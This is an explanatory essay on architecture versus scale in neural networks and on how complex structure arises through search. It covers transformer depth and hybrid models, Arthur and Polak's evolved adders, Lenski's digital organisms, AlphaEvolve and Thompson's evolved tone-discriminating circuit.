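A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers to follow shuffles of five objects in sequences of up to 1,024 steps. One series of models had a width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers. The other had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024. For each shape, they took the best of several seeds and recorded the furthest step at which it was still at least 95% accurate. Two formulas fitted the results closely:

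d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 and n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7,

where d is the depth, w the width and n the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps took about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical construction. Doubling the width added only about seven steps. Both formulas give about 23 steps for a model with 6 layers and a width of 512. With 24 layers the first formula gives about 310 steps, and to reach that by width alone, the second would require a width of hundreds of trillions. That number shows how steep the curve is but shouldn't be taken literally, since it comes from only four widths.

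Training found good solutions in that case, at least with the best seeds, but it often fails to. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The models were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of ten vertices. They also failed on graphs made of two separate groups in which every vertex was linked to all the others in its group. Trying many training settings and adding layers did not help.

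The models failed even though they had enough layers. Ye's group proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links (and no longer ones, if its weights can't be negative). Two layers are enough for nine links, the full length of a ten-vertex chain. But the models had partly learned to guess that two vertices are connected if both have many links, a shortcut that works well on random graphs. Some training graphs contained paths of more than nine links, where the proper method fails in a two-layer model, so training rewarded the shortcut instead.

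When Ye and colleagues removed those graphs from the training data, the same two-layer architecture learned to solve the chains. Removing too many was also harmful, because models trained only on shorter paths did not extend the method to longer ones. Training worked best when the data included paths up to the longest the architecture could handle. Two layers were therefore enough for the general procedure, which the models learned with better data but not with extra layers.

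This result also makes some comparisons of depth and width harder to interpret. Yehudai and colleagues divided about 100,000 parameters between depth and width in several ways and trained the models on connectivity. A single wide layer was as accurate as ten narrow ones on graphs with 100 vertices, and trained much faster. A shallow model can therefore be good enough for a particular set of graphs, but its accuracy doesn't show that it learned to follow paths, because it could have used a shortcut.

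The theorems weaken the scale view less than they may seem to. They rule out relying on ever more width in a shallow network, which fits the earlier finding that one-layer models failed on longer counting sequences at every width tested. But developers who scale up a transformer usually add layers as well, and a modest number of extra layers helps a lot with state tracking. If another standard conjecture is true, though, even logarithmic depth is not enough to compute the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A model would then need a long written calculation or a tool, both of which are structure in the surrounding system.

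### The price of keeping an old architecture

Most text prediction doesn't involve shuffling cups, so theorems about such problems don't show how much an architecture matters for ordinary language. Researchers measure this with compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches a certain loss with an amount of computation C, and a new one reaches the same loss with C/f, the gain is f. A developer who kept the old method and relied on size instead of the new arrangement would need f times as much computation to reach that loss.

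Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used this measure to investigate an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They first took a small modern transformer and replaced one component at a time, such as the activation function or the method of adjusting the weights, with an older version. Most of these replacements reduced efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the change from the previous architecture, made training 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

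That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. Gundlach's group then compared architectures at a range of sizes. Before transformers, the usual choice for language was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It is a recurrent network, which means that it reads tokens one at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers, its state, that it updates at each step. With a loss floor of 1.9, the best results followed these power laws:

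- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The different exponents mean that the gap has no fixed size. To get within 3.4 of the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. (This happens to equal the combined gain from the component tests.) To get within 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Setting the two formulas equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28,

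so every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's computation makes the transformer's advantage about 3.6 times larger. By contrast, transformers with 2017-style components had nearly the same exponent as modern ones.

Size can therefore replace this change of architecture, but as scale increases, the other design needs a growing multiple of the transformer's computation to match it. A laboratory that compared the two designs only in small runs would have underestimated the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues add that a design could even do worse at small scale and better at large scale, in which case small experiments would wrongly eliminate it. More computation made the better architecture more valuable in this comparison, although scaling and new architectures are usually presented as rivals for the same budget.

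The group then extended the curves to the computation used for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because gains multiply. The first two changes, whose value depends on scale, make up 88%. The second is the 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that parameters and training tokens should grow together. It improved how developers scale a model without changing the model's internal arrangement, so architecture's share is closer to 72%.

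The large gains depend heavily on extrapolation. The transformers in the experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest transformer run used around 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, whereas the 2023 figure is 1.3 × 10²². If the true difference between the exponents were 25% smaller, the total of 3,360 would fall to about 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to about 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range. The total is more sensitive to these variations than the claim that scale-dependent changes account for most of it.

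Better tuning of the LSTMs might also narrow the gap. Gundlach's group adjusted the learning rate separately for each design, but found very little published advice on scaling LSTMs. On the other hand, the experiments might understate the transformers' lead, because all the models read only 128 tokens at a time and transformers are known to make better use of long texts.

The choice of baseline also affects claims about progress. Suppose developers modify modern transformers in a way that always doubles their efficiency, then train larger ones each year without inventing anything else. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

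### Combining attention with a running state

Transformers clearly beat LSTMs, even though recurrent networks are good at the task that fixed-depth transformers fail at. An LSTM can follow the cups by storing their current order in its state and updating it after every swap. But the state has a fixed size, so it can't hold everything in a long text, whereas a transformer can attend directly to any earlier token. Merrill and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of recall accounts for most of the gap between transformers and newer recurrent models. This fits the findings on induction heads, which improve prediction by retrieving what followed an earlier token.

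Since the two designs have complementary strengths, developers have begun to build hybrids. Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI proved, again under the standard conjecture, that a hybrid can solve problems neither design can solve alone. In their example, five variables hold positions in a long list of bits. A program swaps the variables' values many times, and the model must then return the bit at the position that one of them now holds. The hybrid's recurrent layers can track the swaps, and its attention layers can retrieve the bit.

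The details of the recurrent layer matter a great deal. The team used a design called Gated DeltaNet, which multiplies its state at each step by a matrix of the form I − βkkᵀ (among other operations). I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 that depends on the current token, and β sets the strength of the update. In the original version β stays below 1, but the team let it go up to 2. Suppose the state holds the values 3 and 5, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1 the result is 4 and 4, so the layer has averaged the two values and lost their order. With β = 2 the result is 5 and 3, so the layer has swapped them.

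In small experiments, hybrids with the wider range remained nearly perfect after 128 swaps. With the original range, the hybrid's accuracy was 36% and the purely recurrent model's was 22%, where guessing gives 20%. Transformers failed as the sequences grew longer. Widening the range added no parameters. This is one of the clearest cases in which a different arrangement achieves something that more units of the old kind did not.

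The team then trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters in which recurrent layers replace three of every four attention layers. They compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size with very similar training. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. After a second stage of training, it was ahead in all five groups of tests, though sometimes only slightly (61.2 to 59.8 in mathematics and 32.9 to 32.1 in programming). Its lead was larger on a test of very long texts (76.9 to 70.9) when the team extended both models in the same way.

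It is less clear that the hybrid won because it can track state. The theory's main examples come from running computer programs, yet after the first stage of training the hybrid was worse at programming than the transformer, scoring 17.1 against 19.6. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation based on the quantization model. On their account, an architecture that can represent more of the separate skills that text calls for learns more from each token, which improves its average loss and not only its results on special problems. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) suggests a more direct test. It predicts that attention should do best where the next token repeats earlier text or closes something opened earlier, such as a bracket, and that recurrent layers should help where the answer depends on a series of ordered updates. If hybrids gained equally on both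 kinds of token, state tracking would be a poor explanation of their advantage.

The scaling results also differ from those for LSTMs. The team trained transformers and hybrids with between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and could not distinguish their scaling exponents. When they assumed an exponent of 0.22 for both, the data-dependent part of the loss had a coefficient of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. All else equal, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as many tokens, at any scale. Separately fitted curves suggest that this ratio grows from 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion, but they are so uncertain that the projected difference in loss at 10²² operations could be zero. Although the hybrid's advantage at 7 billion parameters is well supported, the evidence that it grows with scale is weak.

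### Using the same layers again

Looped transformers offer another way to separate size from arrangement. They run the same layers several times in a row, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports a loss of 2.680 for an eight-block network that ran some of its blocks repeatedly, for twenty steps in all. An ordinary eight-block network with the same number of parameters and the same training text reached 2.738. The looped network achieved its lower loss without extra parameters, but it performed two and a half times as many block computations.

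In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested the idea at Meta with models of up to 1 billion parameters. Repeating the layers improved predictions up to about 16 loops, with diminishing gains. Beyond that, predictions could stop improving or get worse, and some runs became unstable. The team suspected that later loops worked less well because they had to use exactly the same weights, so they gave each loop its own small adjustment. This helped, and in a model with 300 million parameters it increased the number of parameters outside the word-embedding tables by at most 4.3%. However, a model with twice as many separate layers did better still with about the same computation, though it needed 51.4% more parameters.

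Depth provides part of the benefit of a larger network, and extra weights provide another part. Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found that looped models did about as well as ordinary models of equal depth on reasoning tasks but much worse on memorisation. This suggests that depth helps mainly with reasoning and extra weights with memorisation. A procedure such as path doubling can reuse the same weights in every round, but a list of facts needs weights to store it.

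The strongest recent evidence that arrangement can change the return on scale comes from Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They tuned each architecture separately and compared how much computation a standard transformer would need to match it. One of their changes was a small operation between groups of layers, which rescales the running result h and adds back the output e of the first few layers:

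h → Norm(h) + αe.

In a deep transformer the running total tends to grow, so each successive layer changes it by a smaller fraction and the last layers do little. The operation counteracts this without adding layers and with almost no extra computation. Another change made the network deeper by copying its middle layers at some point in the second half of the training run and then training the copies separately.

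| Design | Gain at 10¹⁸ operations | Gain at 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra middle layers only | about 1.08× | about 1.08× |
| Boundary operation only | 1.12× | 1.25× |
| Both | 1.19× | 1.34× |
| Both, with more layers added during training | 1.30× | 1.55× |

Each comparison holds total computation equal. The extra layers gave the same small benefit at every scale, while the boundary operation's advantage grew with scale. Sharing weights between repeated layers required 6% to 16% more computation and did not remove the benefit of growing the network during training.

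The team checked the trend by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much computation as any run used to fit the curves, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. They project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ operations, but that is about 8,000 times the computation used in the check. The model also matched an estimated score for a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the computation, but the training data differed, so the comparison is a poor measure of the architecture's contribution.

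The amount of available text can change which design is best. With plenty of fresh text, looping through the same layers was less efficient than giving each layer its own weights. But when Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as computation increased. Adding loops then took 2.2 times less computation than enlarging the model to reach the same loss, apparently because a model with fewer stored weights is less likely to memorise the text.

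Earlier studies mostly found that changing the architecture shifts the scaling curve without altering its slope. Tuning may explain part of the disagreement. When the team used settings chosen for a standard transformer to train the network with the boundary operation, the improvement in slope disappeared. A new design can therefore look no better than the old one just because researchers have had years to learn how to train the old one.

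## How complex functions are built from simpler ones

The transformer, the hybrid models and the boundary operation came from people who were looking for a better design. Evolution has no designer, and engineers often work by trial and error, yet both produce structures whose thousands of parts have to fit together. Whether an unplanned search can build such a structure in a reasonable time depends mainly on whether pieces of it are useful, or at least stable, before the rest exists.

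### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon made this point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each watch has 1,000 parts. If the phone rings while Tempus is working, his unfinished watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

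Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The chance of adding n parts in a row without one is 0.99ⁿ, and the average number of parts he has to handle before he finishes is

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Parts in each assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly in one go | 0.004% | 90% |
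| Parts handled per finished watch | 2.3 million | about 1,170 |

Tempus therefore takes about 2,000 times as long. Simon's figure is 4,000, because he counts five parts of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is right for an interrupted subassembly but too low for a finished one. The ratio also depends heavily on the rate of interruption. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, Tempus would need only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Subassemblies matter most when a structure has far more parts than anyone could expect to put together without an interruption.

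Simon's second example, which concerns search more directly, is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts, because the clicks confirm each part of the answer before the rest is found. Simon thought stable intermediate forms play the same role in evolution, and he inferred that nature is full of systems made of subsystems because other complex forms would not have had time to evolve.

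He noted that the watch parts always arrive in the right order, which makes the task too easy, while every arrangement of the safe is equally likely, which may make it too hard. He did not know which was closer to biology. In the watchmaker story, Hora also already knows which subassemblies to make, but a search without a plan would have to discover them.

### Growing an adder from NAND gates

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, tested whether it could. Their program began with a single component, the NAND ("not both") gate. It also had a list of needs, such as XOR, comparing two numbers or adding them. A truth table, which gives the correct output for every possible input, defined each need. The program then repeated these steps:

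1. It drew up to 12 components at random from the NAND gate, the constants 0 and 1, and the circuits it had already kept.
2. It wired them together at random, two at a time. Each input of the second component had a 20% chance of becoming an input of the whole circuit, and otherwise went to a random output of the first.
3. It worked out the new circuit's truth table and compared it with every need on the list.
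4. It kept the circuit if no existing one came closer to some need, or if it did the same job as an existing circuit with fewer or cheaper parts.
5. It sealed the new circuit as a single component, available for later combinations, and substituted it wherever the program had used the inferior version.

The program could keep a circuit that was only partly right. One such circuit, TECH-712, was meant to add two 2-bit numbers. It got the two higher digits of the answer right and the lowest one wrong. The program later built a correct 2-bit adder by attaching parts that fixed the lowest digit.

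The full list had 87 needs. With it, the most complex circuits to appear within 250,000 steps included a 4-bit adder and a circuit that tests whether two 4-bit numbers are equal, though no single run produced them all. Arthur and Polak then cut the list to 13 needs that they considered useful for addition, and the program made an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the full list, the program made a wide range of simple circuits, but some runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach even a 4-bit adder.

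An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs. Each of the 2¹⁶ possible input combinations can be assigned any of 2⁹ output combinations, so there are (2⁹)^(2¹⁶), or more than 10^177,554, different functions with 16 inputs and 9 outputs. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), Arthur remarks that anyone who found an 8-bit adder in the computer without knowing its history might suspect an intelligent designer.

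That number exaggerates the difficulty, because almost none of those functions have a small circuit, whereas an adder does. A full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, can be built from nine NAND gates, and a chain of eight full adders, 72 gates in all, can add 8-bit numbers. Networks of 72 NAND gates with 16 inputs can compute fewer than 10³⁰⁰ different functions. Blind search through that many is still hopeless, but the adder is one of the rare functions built by repeating a simple piece in a regular pattern. When Arthur and Polak replaced their needs with random truth tables of the same size, the program often could not reach them, and the random tables also made poor intermediate goals.

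When the full adder was removed from the short list of needs, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. This is surprising because the list still included the half adder, which adds two digits with no incoming carry, and a 2-bit adder takes only three half adders and an OR gate. But four components can be wired together in a great many ways, and apparently too few of the partly correct circuits came any closer to meeting a listed need.

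In some runs, the program found the 2-bit adder before the full adder, because circuits that were nearly full adders were useful parts for both. The program needed some basis for keeping those partial circuits.

Progress was uneven, even though the procedure never changed. Arthur reports in *An Experiment in Evolution*, a book excerpt, that little happened for long periods. A full adder might then appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders would follow fairly quickly. Someone who tested only for 4-bit addition would have seen a sudden new ability. The order of discovery also affected which parts later circuits used. In one run, the program found logical implication before negation, the simpler function, and used implication in dozens of other circuits until more efficient parts replaced it.

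### Programs that evolve

The year before, *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) had studied the same question with digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with errors. Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms, whose 50 instructions could copy the program but not compute anything. Organisms competed for processing time. Those that performed a logic function on numbers from their environment got more of it and so reproduced faster.

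The hardest of the nine rewarded functions was EQU, which compares two 32-bit strings and outputs 1 wherever their bits match, the opposite of XOR. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, more than any other function of two inputs, and performing it multiplied an organism's supply of processing time by 32. An organism was rewarded only if all 32 bits were correct, whereas Arthur and Polak's circuits got credit for answers that were nearly right.

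| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

Too little search does not explain the result in the bottom row. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for everything, because their programs stayed shorter and copied themselves faster. Reinforcement learning failed for a similar reason in Qu's experiments when models never combined two operations correctly and so had no success to build on.

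No particular simpler function was essential, however. The middle row covers 36 environments, one for each function or pair of functions that Lenski and colleagues left unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once in every environment. In the 23 successful populations with full rewards, the parent of the first organism to perform EQU could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one of these parents. The experiment does not show how many rewards would have to be removed before EQU could no longer evolve, since Lenski and colleagues tested nothing between removing two and removing all eight.

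Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor, so they could compare the first organism with EQU to its parent. The two differed by one mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and by two in the other four. But EQU depended on much more than these last mutations. In one population that they studied closely, the first organism with EQU had 60 instructions. They replaced each in turn with an instruction that does nothing and found that 35 were necessary for EQU, 22 of which were also necessary for simpler functions. Most of the structure behind the new function was therefore already in place and used for other functions, which makes this a well-documented case of exaptation.

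In the same population, the mutation just before EQU appeared destroyed the ability to perform NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the organism that performed EQU, it lost EQU. Three of the 23 populations depended on a harmful mutation in this way. A search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed those three solutions, though it might have found others.

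### Where the two experiments agree and differ

Arthur and Polak say their results mirror those of Lenski and colleagues, and the main findings do match. In both experiments, complex functions appeared only when the system also rewarded simpler ones, and the final change was small compared with the structure it completed. Neither system gained a new kind of basic part. The circuits were built entirely from NAND gates, and the organisms used the same 26 instructions throughout.

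The two studies seem to disagree about whether a particular stepping stone can be essential. Removing the full adder stopped progress, while removing any one or two of the simpler functions barely slowed the organisms. (The drop from 46% to 34% could be chance.) The results probably differ more because of the number of alternative routes than because of any difference between circuits and organisms. Arthur and Polak had already cut their list to the needs they thought adders required, and then removed the one that all the larger adders share. The organisms had eight simpler functions that overlapped considerably, so when one was not rewarded, rewards for the others could still preserve much of the same code.

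The two systems also preserve their progress differently. A sealed circuit, like one of Hora's subassemblies, stays intact while the program experiments with copies of it. An organism has only one program, so a mutation that creates one function can damage another. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also eliminated at least one function that the organism's parent had. Sealed components make it easier to build more complex functions, but they prevent one instruction from serving several functions.

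In both cases, people wrote the list of rewards. Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by studying a function that can be built on useful simpler ones, and reply that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That is a fair answer to whether mutation and selection can produce complex functions, but it doesn't explain where a helpful sequence of rewards comes from when nobody has written one. Arthur and Polak's results with random truth tables suggest that many sequences would not help.

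### Why jet engines gained parts

In real technology, people choose the combinations, but Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, argues that new technologies still come from existing ones in much the same way. The laser printer, for example, combined a computer, a laser and a photocopier drum. He does not think this is Darwinian evolution, because the jet engine was not a gradual modification of the piston engine. Combination alone is also not enough, since no arrangement of flint tools makes a medical scanner. Occasionally, he says, people add a new basic component by using existing technology to harness a newly discovered phenomenon, such as the way atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. The circuit experiment did not need new basic components because any logic function can be built from NAND gates.

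Existing technologies also grow. In *Technologies and Improvement*, Arthur (2008) describes how engineers push a technology until some part of it reaches a limit. They then either substitute a better part or add a new system that works around the limit, which he calls structural deepening. The compressor of the jet engine is his main case:

1. Engineers replaced two or three compressors with a larger assembly of them.
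2. The larger assembly had to work in varied conditions, so they added vanes to regulate the air entering it.
3. The vanes needed a control system to sense the conditions and adjust them.
4. Air at the higher pressure could surge backwards through the compressor, so they added valves to release it.
5. The valves needed sensors and controls of their own.

Frank Whittle's 1936 prototype jet engine had a few hundred parts. A modern equivalent has more than 22,000 and is 40 to 50 times as powerful. The added systems don't account for all of that increase in power. Better materials and better versions of the original parts also contributed, and engineers added some systems for safety or to cope with ice.

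The case complicates the idea that new structure means new function. Each added system does something that no part of Whittle's engine did, but the engine as a whole still produces thrust, as his did, and most of the new structure helps it do that better. Arthur thinks such additions eventually bring diminishing returns, until somebody introduces a design based on a different principle. Critics of language models could describe the transformer this way, as an old principle that now needs a growing number of workarounds. But Arthur's theory gives no way to tell beforehand when a technology has reached that stage, and he says the process isn't predictable.

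### AI systems that search for programs

Language models can now build new programs from earlier ones. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores candidates. The system picks earlier programs from a database and shows them to a language model with their scores. The model proposes changes to the code, the system scores the result, and promising versions go back into the database. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) stresses that these changes, unlike ordinary mutations, are not random, because the model draws on the logic of the earlier programs and on the user's advice.

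Simon described two ways to narrow a search: feedback on partial results and experience with similar problems. Lenski's organisms evolved with only feedback. A language model is trained on a vast amount of code, so it adds experience. AlphaEvolve needed thousands of samples from its models, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions from weaker ones.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it for about 20%. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 49 for the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers.

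AlphaEvolve's 48-product method came from both new structure and tuning. AlphaEvolve modified a program that searches for multiplication methods, rather than rearranging the multiplications directly, and the successful version came after 15 rounds of changes. Some changes added components, such as random noise and a penalty that pushed numbers towards whole or half values. Others changed numerical settings, such as the range of learning rates to try. The two kinds of change are hard to separate because the new components brought their own settings, and the number of adjustable settings grew from 2 to 13. Most of the components are familiar techniques, so the novelty is mainly in their combination. The method the program found is new structure in a stricter sense, since no setting of Strassen's method would reduce its 49 products to 48.

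The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the result matters much, though he does not dispute that the structure is new. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so for matrices of ordinary numbers the new method could need anywhere from 50 to 144. He is more impressed by the engineering results, such as recovering 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres and cutting the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* challenges AI systems to find a method with 47 multiplications or fewer, but warns that sheer computation might solve the problem without yielding any mathematical insight.

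AlphaEvolve can also search for neural network architectures. In Novikov and colleagues' example, the language model proposes expanding an image classifier from three blocks of layers to six and changing a training setting. Neither change adds a new kind of component to the network.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) tested four similar systems more systematically in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They recorded 121 runs on 16 problems in mathematics and programming, then used a language model to classify every change to the code. Tuning numerical settings was the most common type of change. Changes to a program's overall design were less common, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.6 times those of other changes. For changes that brought in an outside software library, the odds were 3.6 times those of other changes, although the model and human reviewers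 agreed least on this category. The systems also wasted effort, since about 30% of the lines they added in a typical run were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

To separate structure from tuning, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure s with adjustable numbers θ. They define the tuning gap as

Δ = f* − max f(s(θ)),

where f* is the best score in the whole run and the maximum is the best score anyone could get from one earlier program by changing only its numbers. A large gap means that later changes to the structure were important. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and gave a standard tuning method 24 attempts at each. In 13 of the 15 cases where they compared the result with the run's final best score, tuning alone matched or beat it. In one geometry problem, the run ended with a score of 0.521, and tuning a program from the middle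 of it reached 0.886.

Much of the later progress in these runs was therefore tuning, or no better than tuning. But the test used programs from the middle of the runs, after the systems had already changed the structure of the starting program, so it gives little evidence about how important those early changes were. Runs of 100 steps with mostly mid-sized models may also underestimate what longer searches with stronger models can do.

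A project from November 2026 is harder to explain as tuning. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes teams of AI agents, running on Google's Gemini 4, that designed circuits for quantum computers. According to *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026), each team pursued its own ideas, then shared its results, partial progress and dead ends with the others. The agents also had to prove that their circuits worked in Lean, a proof-checking language.

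The agents' circuit for arcsin, a function that many quantum algorithms use to load numbers, needs less than 1/290 of the computing resources of the best previous one. For a simulation of nuclear fusion, らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026) reports an 11.8-fold reduction in computing resources and a drop in memory from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338. The resources a quantum circuit needs depend largely on which operations it performs and in what order, so savings this large probably come from rearranging the operations. As with AlphaEvolve, the function was fixed in advance, and the agents found a more efficient structure for it.

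## How designed, evolved and trained structures differ

Two circuits can do the same job and still differ in how easily people can understand them, repair them or reuse their parts. In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argued that these differences follow from how a system came about. Designed systems are predictable and efficient, and people understand their subsystems well enough to reuse them elsewhere. But designed systems break easily, and Jurvetson thinks they have solved only simple problems. Evolved systems are robust and well adapted to their surroundings, but their parts are hard to understand, which he calls "subsystem inscrutability". Someone who evolves a program may know exactly how the search worked but not how the resulting program works.

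Jurvetson's example is a sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved, which worked well but had mysterious code. Jurvetson adds that engineers can't move a subsystem from one evolved system to another until they work out where it begins and ends. He counts the training of neural networks as a kind of evolution, so his argument implies that trained networks should be inscrutable too.

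His evidence that design has handled only simple problems is weak. He points out that Microsoft Word is larger than the human genome, but a genome works only inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it, so their sizes are a poor measure of their relative complexity. His claims about robustness and inscrutability are easier to test.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known inscrutable circuit. Thompson used a chip on which a computer can set each cell's logic function and its connections to neighbouring cells. The circuit received a voltage that switched between high and low at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and had to output a steady 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

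The circuit had no clock and no external parts for measuring time. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible. Thompson's procedure worked like this:

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string specified the functions and connections of 100 cells in one corner of the chip.
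2. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and recorded the output.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents that were more likely to be high scorers, often by combining two strings, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each.

The score was

F = |k₁·S₁ − k₁₀·S₁₀| / 10,

where S₁ and S₁₀ are the output voltages added up over all the bursts of each tone. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₁₀ so that a circuit which merely copied its input would score zero. This formula rewards even a slight difference between the two outputs. In earlier attempts he had counted only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, and those attempts failed.

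The best circuit in the first generation produced 5 volts regardless of its input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The run lasted two to three weeks and tested at most 250,000 of the roughly 10⁵⁴² possible settings.

Thompson then held the outputs of cells constant to find which ones affected the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. Holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell received its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

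Later analysis explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths of important signals, and interfering with them slightly changes how long those signals take to travel. Most of the circuit amplifies a small difference present at the end of each pulse and turns it into a steady output. But the circuit is inactive during the pulse, and no one found out how the chip retains the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

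The circuit worked reliably only under conditions like those in which it evolved. It performed perfectly across the 10°C range that occurred during the experiment. At 43.0°C, the output for the faster tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and at 23.5°C the output for the slower tone briefly rose to 5 volts. When Thompson moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

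A conventional digital circuit normally works on any chip of the same model, because its designer ignores small differences in voltage and timing. Thompson notes that designers divide a system into parts they can understand, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at higher levels. These restrictions make a circuit easier to understand, but they rule out physical effects that his circuit used. He thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more of the chip.

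### Why small changes break machines

In a 1989 paper, the engineer Eric Drexler made a more careful version of Jurvetson's claim that designed systems break easily. According to his summary, quoted in Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection*, a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates small, uncoordinated structural changes and stays competitive after each one.

Suppose widening a pipe in a machine requires matching changes to nine other parts. If each change has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in any new copy, all ten will appear together about once in 10³⁰ copies. If each change is useful by itself and is kept, all ten can accumulate one after another in about 10,000 copies. Animals can often manage with one change because their tissues adjust to each other. When a bone grows longer, for example, the skin and blood vessels around it grow too.

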